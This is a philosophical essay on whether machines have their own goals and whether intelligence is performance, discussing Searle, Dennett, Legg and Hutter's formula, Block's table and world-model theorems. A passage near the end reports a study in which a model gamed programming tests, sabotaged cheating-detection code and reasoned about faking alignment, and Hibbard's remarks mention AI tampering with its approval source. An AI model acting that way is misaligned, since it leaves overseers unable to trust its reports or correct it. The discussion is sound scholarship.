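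Her argument would apply to every machine that people design for a purpose, including future ones. She applies it even to synthetic life forms that could reproduce, because their reproduction would serve the research project that created them. This is hard to accept in a case described on the web page *Artefacts*, where scientists synthesise human beings from the same kind of tissue as ours. The page says these people could have pains, desires and purposes just as we do. Suppose a company makes such a woman to work as a nurse, and she decides she would rather be a sailor. The company's plans explain why she exists, but her wish to go to sea is not a sub-goal of those plans.

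So something can be made for a purpose and still have goals of its own. Searle could agree, since he allows that an artefact with the brain's causal powers could have a mind. Critics who think computers differ from the synthetic nurse have to explain what she has that computers lack.

### Teleonomy and teleology

Lerchner's answer would be experience. He uses "teleonomy" for simulated agency and "teleology" for the physical presence of a subject.

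Teleology, the older term, means explanation by purposes. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced "teleonomy" in 1958 because his colleagues would say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but hesitated to say that it came ashore to lay them. The new word let them describe behaviour as directed at an end without suggesting that a future event caused it or that the turtle had planned it. In the biologists' sense, teleonomic behaviour is not simulated, because the turtle really is going up the beach to lay eggs, whether or not it experiences anything.

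If a machine's behaviour is teleonomic in the biologists' sense, it is goal-directed, and the remaining dispute is whether the machine is also a subject. Lerchner gives no argument that a machine must be a subject to have goals of its own. His requirement excludes machines that are supposed to become subjects by running a program, but it does not exclude a synthetic system with the right physical processes. The candidate processes he mentions include self-production and the regulation of energy in living systems.

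*Artefacts* comes closer to explaining why goals might require experience. It contrasts a doctor with an expert system, a program that diagnoses illnesses by asking questions. If we ask why the program requested information about a patient's fever, it can give the hypothesis it is testing. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach its highest goal, producing the answer we requested. A doctor may also want to ease suffering, or may find the case fascinating. *Artefacts* calls the program's goals output goals and the doctor's additional ones satisfaction goals, and suggests that a system without satisfaction goals has goals only in a weak sense.

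This contrast combines two differences. First, the expert system aims only at an answer on a screen, but a hospital's computer could reorder vaccines and change the cleaning schedule whenever infections rose. Its highest goal would then be to keep infections on the wards low. Second, the doctor would be glad if infections fell. More elaborate goals would not make the computer glad, but whether it must be able to feel glad in order to have a goal is a separate question.

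### Having something at stake

A bacterium that finds no food dies, while the heating controller is no worse off in a cold house. Many critics think this difference matters more than who made the controller. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called living things autopoietic, or self-making, because a cell continually produces the molecules it consists of. A clock or a computer is allopoietic, meaning that something else makes and assembles its parts. Bishop and Nasuto argue that hunger matters to an animal because of how its body maintains itself, and that nobody outside the animal has to give it that importance.

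The philosopher Mark Bickhard derives a standard of correct and incorrect from self-maintenance. A candle flame lasts only because its heat melts wax and draws in air. A bacterium can also change what it does to keep itself going. It swims straight while the sugar around it increases, and tumbles into a new direction when the sugar decreases. As Bishop and Nasuto explain his view, a representation is correct if acting on it helps to maintain the system, and incorrect otherwise. A bacterium can therefore make a mistake, for instance by following a trail of saccharin, which does not feed it. This standard would apply to bacteria even in a world without people, whereas Searle held that people supply all standards for how organs should work.

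In *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2024) argues that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an outside agent provides an algorithm with its target. He thinks AI research is extremely unlikely to get beyond mimicry within its present algorithmic framework.

A robot that drives to its charger when its battery runs low looks after itself in a small way. Bishop and Nasuto require much more of it. Its own activity would have to produce and sustain its materials, structure and control processes. They rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie, who studied systems in which everything that makes or repairs a part is itself made by the system. Louie holds that a system either has this property, called closure, or lacks it. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that adding components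 to a machine cannot give it closure.

If they are right, no present computer or robot has anything at stake, however capable it is, and neither would a larger one of the same kind. But they accept that a non-biological system could in principle have the right organisation to have something at stake. They would presumably disagree with Popa about a synthetic cell that fed and repaired itself. She would trace its goals to the research project, while they would say it had an interest in its own survival even if the project's funding ran out.

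The requirement of strict closure is difficult to apply even to people. A man with a pacemaker relies on it to keep his heart beating, and his body can neither make nor repair it, yet he still has goals. Bishop and Nasuto could answer that his body still produces nearly all of itself, but closure in Louie's sense does not come in degrees.

Many goals also have little to do with staying alive. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die. A soldier who sees a grenade land among his friends may throw himself on it. His belief that the grenade is there is true, but acting on it kills him, so Bickhard's rule gives the wrong answer when applied directly to this belief. Bickhard's defenders can say that self-maintenance is only the starting point, and that organisms develop other standards from it as they learn and live together. That is plausible, but it means a goal can be an organism's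 own without serving its survival.

The self-maintenance requirement is best at explaining how an outcome can be good or bad for a system, but it does not explain why a system must be able to benefit from an outcome in order to pursue it. A machine might search persistently for something, and correct its course when we interfere, without benefiting from finding it.

### Dennett's robot and the sleeper

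Dennett agreed that the goals of artefacts derive from their makers, but argued that ours are derived too. He asks us to imagine someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than 400 years, and the sleeper can't count on distant descendants to look after it. A fixed installation, even in a well-chosen place, could not move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So the sleeper builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

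Nobody will be awake to steer the robot, so it has to find energy, recognise danger and make its own plans. If other people have the same idea, it will meet rival robots and have to judge when to compete and when to form alliances. It will work out subsidiary goals from its main one, and some of these may take a century to achieve. It may even abandon its mission if another robot persuades it to serve a different cause. Yet someone who holds that artefacts have only derived goals must say that the robot never really plans or decides anything, and only behaves as if it did.

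Dennett then compares the robot with us. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines that exist because they preserve their genes. If the robot has no real goals because it exists to protect a sleeper, then by the same reasoning we have none, because we exist to preserve genes. Our case looks even worse, since the sleeper wanted something and genes can't. Dennett concludes that human purposes are real even though they derive from natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing. People who use contraception pursue their own aims, which don't help preserve their genes, just as the robot may come to neglect the sleeper.

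Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, argues that natural selection does not relate to us as a programmer relates to a computer. He first mentions a dispute over whether selection can explain an organism's traits at all. The philosopher Elliott Sober says it only eliminates organisms. Suppose an animal has two offspring, one with a useful new mutation. The other dies young, and the survivor passes the mutation on to its own offspring. Mutation and inheritance explain why the grandchild has the trait, and its uncle's death seems irrelevant. Nanay notes that others reject this argument, and his own does not depend on it.

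His other objection is that a derived function requires more than a partial explanation. His shirt is white partly because he didn't spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. A corkscrew's function is derived because its design is enough to settle what the corkscrew is for. Selection does not settle a heart's function so directly, because it acted on our ancestors' hearts, and we must also show that a heart today belongs to the same type as theirs. Shape can't define the type, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent can't either, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share their descent but are different kinds of limb. If we define hearts as whatever has the function of pumping blood, we assume the function we were trying to explain.

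Nanay concludes that a computer's states are derived in a way that ours are not, but he stresses that this does not show that computers can't think. His argument weakens the comparison between selection and design, but the synthetic nurse still counts against the principle that a goal is unreal if it originates in someone else's purposes. He also assumes that a programmer's design determines what a computer's states are for, which is more plausible for a calculator than for a machine that learns.

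When Dennett raised the case of the robot, Dretske replied that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, but could not have it when it is first made. Fodor objected to theories of this kind that nothing marks the end of the learning period, so we can't say when a state's meaning becomes fixed. Dennett added that if learning can give a state its meaning, then evolution, which also works by trial and error, should be able to give meaning to innate states.

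Dennett's argument is strong against critics who object only to where a machine's goals came from. It is weaker against Bishop and Nasuto, who can say that evolution produced organisms with something at stake and that engineers have not yet built a machine like that. The robot Dennett describes avoids danger and looks for energy, but it does not make its own parts. Many people who are sure they know what they mean will also reject his view that when two interpretations of a person are equally good, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

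### Goals that nobody assigned

Dennett also described a robot whose utterances its designers can't interpret, so they have to ask the robot what it means. In *How to Psychoanalyze a Robot*, Levy (2003) replies that even if such a robot were possible, it would not undermine the existence of original intentionality. But the example also supports the more modest claim that a machine's states need not mean what its makers had in mind. Experiments with trained programs show that their goals, similarly, need not be the ones their makers intended.

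For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) trained programs to play CoinRun, a video game in which a figure runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that it does more of whatever has earned reward. They rewarded the programs only for reaching the coin, but in all of the roughly 100,000 training levels the coin was at the far right-hand end.

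When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the programs still dodged the monsters and jumped the gaps skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They did this much less if even 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Langosco and colleagues call such failures goal misgeneralisation, because the program keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

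In another of their games, the programs earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the programs kept collecting them long after they had enough for all the chests. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in 2026 did this to a lesser degree, picking up a useless key in some of its mazes.

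Popa can say that a program that runs past the coin is malfunctioning, because its designers wanted it to get the coin. On the selected-function account, the program's function is also to get coins, because training rewarded this. But running to the end does not fit Popa's description of goals that machines set themselves. It was a means to the coin during training, and a sub-goal should lose its point when it no longer serves the main goal. The program kept running to the end even when this no longer led to the coin. The designers caused this tendency, as the Glasgow parents caused their daughter's accent, but it did not match anything the designers wanted. Jaeger is right that an outside agent supplied the target, but the program learned to pursue a different one.

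In the experiment, moving the coin showed that the coin was not the goal guiding the program in those runs, and this conclusion does not depend on what the designers intended. The program might have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right, and only further tests could tell which.

Later work found that language models can acquire much broader tendencies. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) gave an Anthropic model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. One trick was to end the program early, so that the tests reported success without checking the answer. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help write software for detecting such cheating, it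 tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about pretending to share the developers' aims.

The researchers repeated the training with an instruction that made cheating acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. So what the model learned depended heavily on how the instructions presented the cheating, not only on the reward for it.

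This is weaker evidence of a goal than the moved coin. A language model learns from text that people wrote, including stories about deceitful machines, and it may produce the words of such a character without pursuing any one outcome. The sabotage is stronger evidence than the statements about goals, because it was something the model did to the code. To show that a single goal caused the sabotage, the researchers would have to change the circumstances and find that the model adjusted its methods to reach the same result.

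Neither experiment gives any reason to think that the outcome mattered to the machine. The CoinRun program was in the same condition after a run whether the figure had reached the coin, the wall or neither, whereas an animal that fails to find food grows weaker. Training does remove the settings that earn little reward, much as natural selection removes bacteria that can't find food, but the researchers' software does the removing, and the program does nothing to keep itself in existence. By Bishop and Nasuto's standard, it has nothing at stake. Even so, running to the end of the level was not the designers' goal, because they wanted the figure to reach the coin.

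## Whether intelligence is performance or needs a mind behind it

The CoinRun programs dodged monsters and jumped gaps skilfully even when they ran past the coin. Many people would call this skill a simple kind of intelligence, whatever they thought about the programs' goals, but Searle would not. In a passage Hibbard quotes from his 2014 review, Searle says that what matters in building an artificial brain is "the inner mental processes, not the external behavior". He thinks the behaviour will express the processes if they are right and is irrelevant if they are wrong.

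In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) instead define intelligence by performance. They collected definitions from psychologists and computer scientists and looked for what the definitions shared. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned this into a formula with no term for understanding or experience. Searle requires real intelligence to be observer-independent. If Legg and Hutter are right, a machine meets that requirement if its score doesn't depend on how people regard it.

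### Legg and Hutter's measure

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent then takes an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter use rewards because we can't explain a task to a dog or a simple machine, but we can train a dog with treats.

One example is a game with two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, "1" is right half the time and "0" and "2" are each right a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses "1" wins an average of 50 cents a round. If the coins are heavily biased, a more intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

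The formula combines an agent's results in all possible games of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, described by how likely it is to take each action after any series of observations, rewards and actions. μ is an environment, described by how likely it is to send each observation and reward. E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a fixed computer called the reference machine. Σ means we add up the results, and the total, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence.

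The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit in its description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. If an agent's expected reward is 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second, the two environments add about 0.0008 and 0.0000005 to its score.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but it gives 58 when k is 5. We count 10 as the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

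They also distinguish intelligence from success on a single occasion. Suppose a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to them one at a time and asks you "Yes or no?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, even if the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who gives it. Someone too dim to notice the pattern might say no and survive. The formula allows for such cases because it adds up expected rewards over many environments.

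IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, because it could only play chess. A simple program that recorded which actions had brought rewards after each observation would do better, since it could exploit easy patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the best expected result, would get the highest possible score. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K in every case. Legg and Hutter therefore suggest estimating Υ by testing an agent on a large sample of environments.

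### The reward, the wiring and the reference machine

Legg and Hutter concede that reward is, strictly speaking, "an interpretation of the state of the environment", because the universe contains no rewards for particular agents. In people, they say, this interpretation happens inside the person, as when touching something hot causes pain. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent, but for simplicity they make the goal system part of the environment.

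We have to choose a reward before we can score the heating controller, which sounds like the concession Searle needs, but we don't choose how well the controller does. It does well if we reward it whenever the room is between 18 and 20 °C, and badly if we reward it for keeping the room below 10 °C. We also don't have to decide which reward is right, because the formula includes both, along with every other reward rule that a computer could calculate.

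The test assumes that the agent is trying to collect the rewards. A brilliant mathematician who ignored them and thought about prime numbers would score no better than an unintelligent person. Legg and Hutter admit that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any objective, but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. The mathematician does have an objective, but the test doesn't reward it.

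The observations and actions in the formula are symbols, such as "cold" and "left", but a real machine has voltages on its wires, so somebody has to connect the machine to the test. If an engineer connects the "left" wire to a motor that turns the machine right, the machine's behaviour may change and its score may fall. Merely renaming the wires changes nothing, as when the manufacturer of the heating controller issued a new manual.

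The reference machine causes more trouble. Changing it adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of any shortest program, namely the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. But a few bits can change which of two agents is the more intelligent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A can expect a reward of 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent B the reverse. If the maze takes 2 bits to describe and the card game takes 4, their weights are 1/4 and 1/16, and the scores are

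A: 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.2125

B: 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.1

On a reference machine where the card game takes 2 bits and the maze takes 4, the scores change places.

Legg and Hutter expect such effects to be small for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to choose one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticises their use of Occam's razor to justify the weights in their definition of intelligence. Without that justification, one could just as well give more weight to the tasks people care about most.

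So whether A is more intelligent than B may have no answer until somebody chooses the weights. This is a gap in a definition that Legg and Hutter describe as free of subjective criteria, but it doesn't make intelligence observer-relative in Searle's sense. Once we have chosen a reference machine, A's score depends only on what A would do. It would stay the same if everybody stopped thinking of A as intelligent, whereas a banknote would lose its value if everybody stopped thinking of it as money. And if one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it scores higher on every reference machine.

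### Block's lookup table

Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Its answers are as good as a person's, although it never works anything out. Block concluded that behaviour alone does not make a thing intelligent. Unlike Searle's objection, his is about how the machine arrives at its answers and does not depend on consciousness or observers.

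Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether a machine with a very high score uses a clever method or a gigantic table, because either way it can solve a huge range of problems. They answer the Chinese Room in the same way. If understanding makes no difference to performance, it doesn't concern them in practice, and they are not sure how to define it. If it does make a difference, their measure already accounts for it.

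The formula does not exclude the table, even though it covers infinitely many environments and a table has only finitely many entries. The weights add up to a finite total, so a finite number of environments accounts for nearly all of any agent's score. In each of these, the agent gets nearly all of its expected reward within a finite number of steps. A table that copied the agent's choices for that long could come arbitrarily close to the agent's score. Anyone who thinks the table is unintelligent therefore has to appeal to how the machine works inside.

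Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, does this by comparing what a system can produce with the size of the system. Choi defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N(S) is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C(S) is the length of the program and data needed to specify it. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help us to describe the other more briefly.

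For example, a multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or 700 bits. Its density is the logarithm of 100 to base 2, about 6.6, divided by 700, which is about 0.01. A table with 10,000 products needs at least 70,000 bits, so its density is below 0.0002. The method we learn at school needs only the small table and some rules for carrying, which Choi puts at about 800 bits altogether. For two numbers of n digits each, its density is about 6.6n/800, which is 0.02 for two-digit numbers and more than 8 for thousand-digit numbers. Choi says that a system knows a domain if its density grows without limit as the domain grows, and memorises it if its density falls towards zero.

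Block's machine answers from a memorised table of replies. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words. If each reply takes about 1,300 bits, the table needs about 10⁴⁰³ bits and has a density of roughly 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in which to store it. Block needed the table only to be conceivable, so its size does not refute his argument. Under Choi's definition, however, the machine would not be intelligent even if somebody could build the table, which is the conclusion Block wanted.

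Choi uses a similar argument to reinterpret the Chinese Room. A Chinese speaker can ask for the product of any two numbers, and a finite rule book cannot list every answer, so it must contain a method for multiplying. Someone who understood arithmetic had to write that method, but it works on problems the writer never considered. Searle never said that his rule book was a table of answers, so he could accept all this and still deny that the book understands anything.

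Under this definition, whether a circuit knows addition can depend on how we describe the circuit. According to Choi, an electronic circuit that adds numbers of a certain length computes sums but does not know addition, because longer numbers need more gates and the density never grows. A man who can add single digits and carry does know addition, because he can use the same few rules on any sum if he has enough paper. But an adding circuit can be made of many copies of one small unit, so we could specify it by describing the unit once and giving the number of copies. On that description, the density grows without limit, and the circuit does know addition. Choi accepts that C depends on the level of description and says that doubling or halving it doesn't affect whether the density grows, but this new description changes C by much more than that.

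If anything we could map onto a program were intelligent, Putnam's rock would have as much intelligence as we liked. Choi replies to Putnam that relabelling states after the fact doesn't create independent outputs, because a wall's earlier motions determine its later ones. But a computer's earlier states also determine its later ones, so Choi's reply has to rely on the condition that different inputs produce different outputs. This condition resembles Chalmers's requirement about what would have happened otherwise.

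Choi concedes that a source of truly random noise technically meets even that condition, but excludes noise because its outputs are not correct answers to anything. Correctness depends on the domain, since 1 + 1 = 0 is correct in some number systems. So Choi's account needs somebody to specify a task to exclude noise, because the condition that needs no observer would count noise as intelligent. As with rewards, though, people who specify ordinary multiplication don't thereby decide whether a machine multiplies correctly.

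### What a capable agent must contain

Block's table shows that a system can give good answers without working them out. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argued that a robot can behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings, without an internal representation of them, because "the world is its own best model". But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks must have a model of its environment.

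A world model here means a set of probabilities, one for each way an action might turn out. Suppose a sticky door opens 30 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it. We ask the robot to push the door ten times and let it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them. If k is 2, the better choice is "more than 2", which has a 62 per cent chance of success. If k is 3, the better choice is "at most 3", with a 65 per cent chance. If a competent robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k rises from 2 to 3, we can infer that the door opens about three times in ten, without examining the robot's insides or testing the door ourselves.

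Richens and colleagues proved that an agent's choices between such goals determine the probability P of any outcome to within this margin:

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For the sticky door and a 10 per cent failure rate, the error is at most about 0.07 if n is 100, and 0.007 if n is 10,000. An agent that is good at longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate model.

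The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that its probabilities never change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, always see which state it is in, and never act at random. It must also stay within the failure rate on every goal of the relevant kind, although the proof uses only a small set of these goals. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals. The researchers still recovered fairly accurate models from these agents, and the models' average error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

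Short-sighted agents, which are good only at goals they must reach with their next action, are an exception, because no procedure can recover the probabilities from their choices. The heating controller is similar because it can respond to the present temperature without a record of how fast the room warms up. Richens and colleagues also criticise an older theorem, which claims that every good regulator of a system is a model of that system. They point out that a rule of always taking the same action could count as a model by the theorem's definition.

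*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and cannot see everything. Their failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between two goals would do at least half as well as possible and reveal nothing. A robot that can't see the door may choose the right bet, push at random moments and succeed without knowing that it has. The theorem still applies to this robot because its goals are about the door itself. If the goals were only about what the robot observes, it might not need to know anything about the door.

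Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that an agent do well on average. If one bet has an 80 per cent chance of success and the other 20 per cent, choosing the wrong one loses three-quarters of the best possible result. An agent that falls 6 per cent short of the best possible result on such bets can therefore choose wrongly at most 8 per cent of the time. Nayebi also proved that agents that can't see everything need a memory that distinguishes past events that call for different predictions. But he notes that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

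These results do not refute Block. Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's choices alone, so a lookup table that made the same choices would contain a world model in the same sense. They say that they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan, and that they make no claim about what it knows in a deeper sense. Searle could add that the person in the Chinese Room understands no more just because an outsider can extract probabilities from the answers.

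The theorems rule out success that is unrelated to how the world works. If somebody oiled the door so that it opened 80 per cent of the time, a robot that kept making the same bets would start to lose. Renaming the robot's states would not help it win, so the match between its choices and the door does not depend on how anyone labels those states.

### What test scores show

The neuroscientist Anil Seth says, roughly, that intelligence is about doing and consciousness is about being or feeling. Choi cites him on how often people confuse the two. If Seth is right, a machine could get better at doing things without feeling anything, and its test results would be evidence only about its intelligence.

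A good test result is not always good evidence even of general ability. Legg and Hutter note that people once regarded feats of memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of intelligence, although these are trivial for a machine. They also point out that a machine could get a respectable IQ score with separate programs for tasks such as shapes, number sequences and verbal analogies, and be next to useless for anything else. Treating an IQ score as a measure of general ability assumes that the test-taker is not built this way, which is true of people but may not be true of computers.

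People who define intelligence by performance can answer that such a machine needs more varied tests. If it also did well in environments new to both it and its designers, these people would take its score as direct evidence of intelligence, because it could not have succeeded just by looking up stored answers. Any set of tests would still be a small sample of the environments that Legg and Hutter's formula covers. If people picked the sample because it interested them, a high score would not estimate Υ, which weights environments without regard to human interests.

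Searle could accept any score a machine achieved without giving up his argument, because he never predicted that machines would fail. For the same reason, nobody can use his argument to predict that machines will soon reach a limit. In the review he asks who cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly planes, drive cars and win at chess. He would say that the scores measure how well the machine does what we use it for, and that calling this intelligence is a manner of speaking.

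### Danger without malice

Searle claimed that malice can't be real without consciousness. He concluded from this that there was no real danger of superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves."

Hibbard replies that many of the dangers don't involve malice. Google put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, although nobody thought the cars were malicious. Hibbard thinks computers able to run the world economy and keep everybody company would be far more dangerous than those cars. Such a machine might delude itself about what it observes, or tamper with the source of its approval, for example by changing the people who give it. Legg and Hutter mention a similar problem with their own framework, in which an agent that controlled its rewards could give itself the maximum. Hibbard adds that people competing with one another will use powerful machines as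 tools and may be careless about the risks.

Chalmers makes a more general reply in his paper *The Singularity*, which a contributor quotes in Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an online discussion of the review. He believes that a system with the same computational structure as a person would also have a mind, but he sets this belief aside for his argument and measures intelligence only by a system's physical outputs and its dispositions to produce them. He says that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent".

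The same contributor found that Searle defends his claim about malice by comparing human thinking with the spell-checker on a laptop. The contributor doubts that this comparison shows anything about all possible computers, or that it rules out motivation in the sense Bostrom needs. A spell-checker is a poor model for the machines Bostrom describes, because it doesn't look for another way to reach a result when somebody blocks the first.

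Searle may be right that malice requires consciousness. Malice means wanting somebody to suffer, and it is hard to see how something that feels nothing could want that. But a burglar who breaks a window to steal silver does harm without necessarily wanting the owner to suffer. The Anthropic model that tried to sabotage software for detecting its cheating may have had no real motives at all. Blaming the model would then make no sense, but any code it spoiled would be just as useless for detecting cheating.
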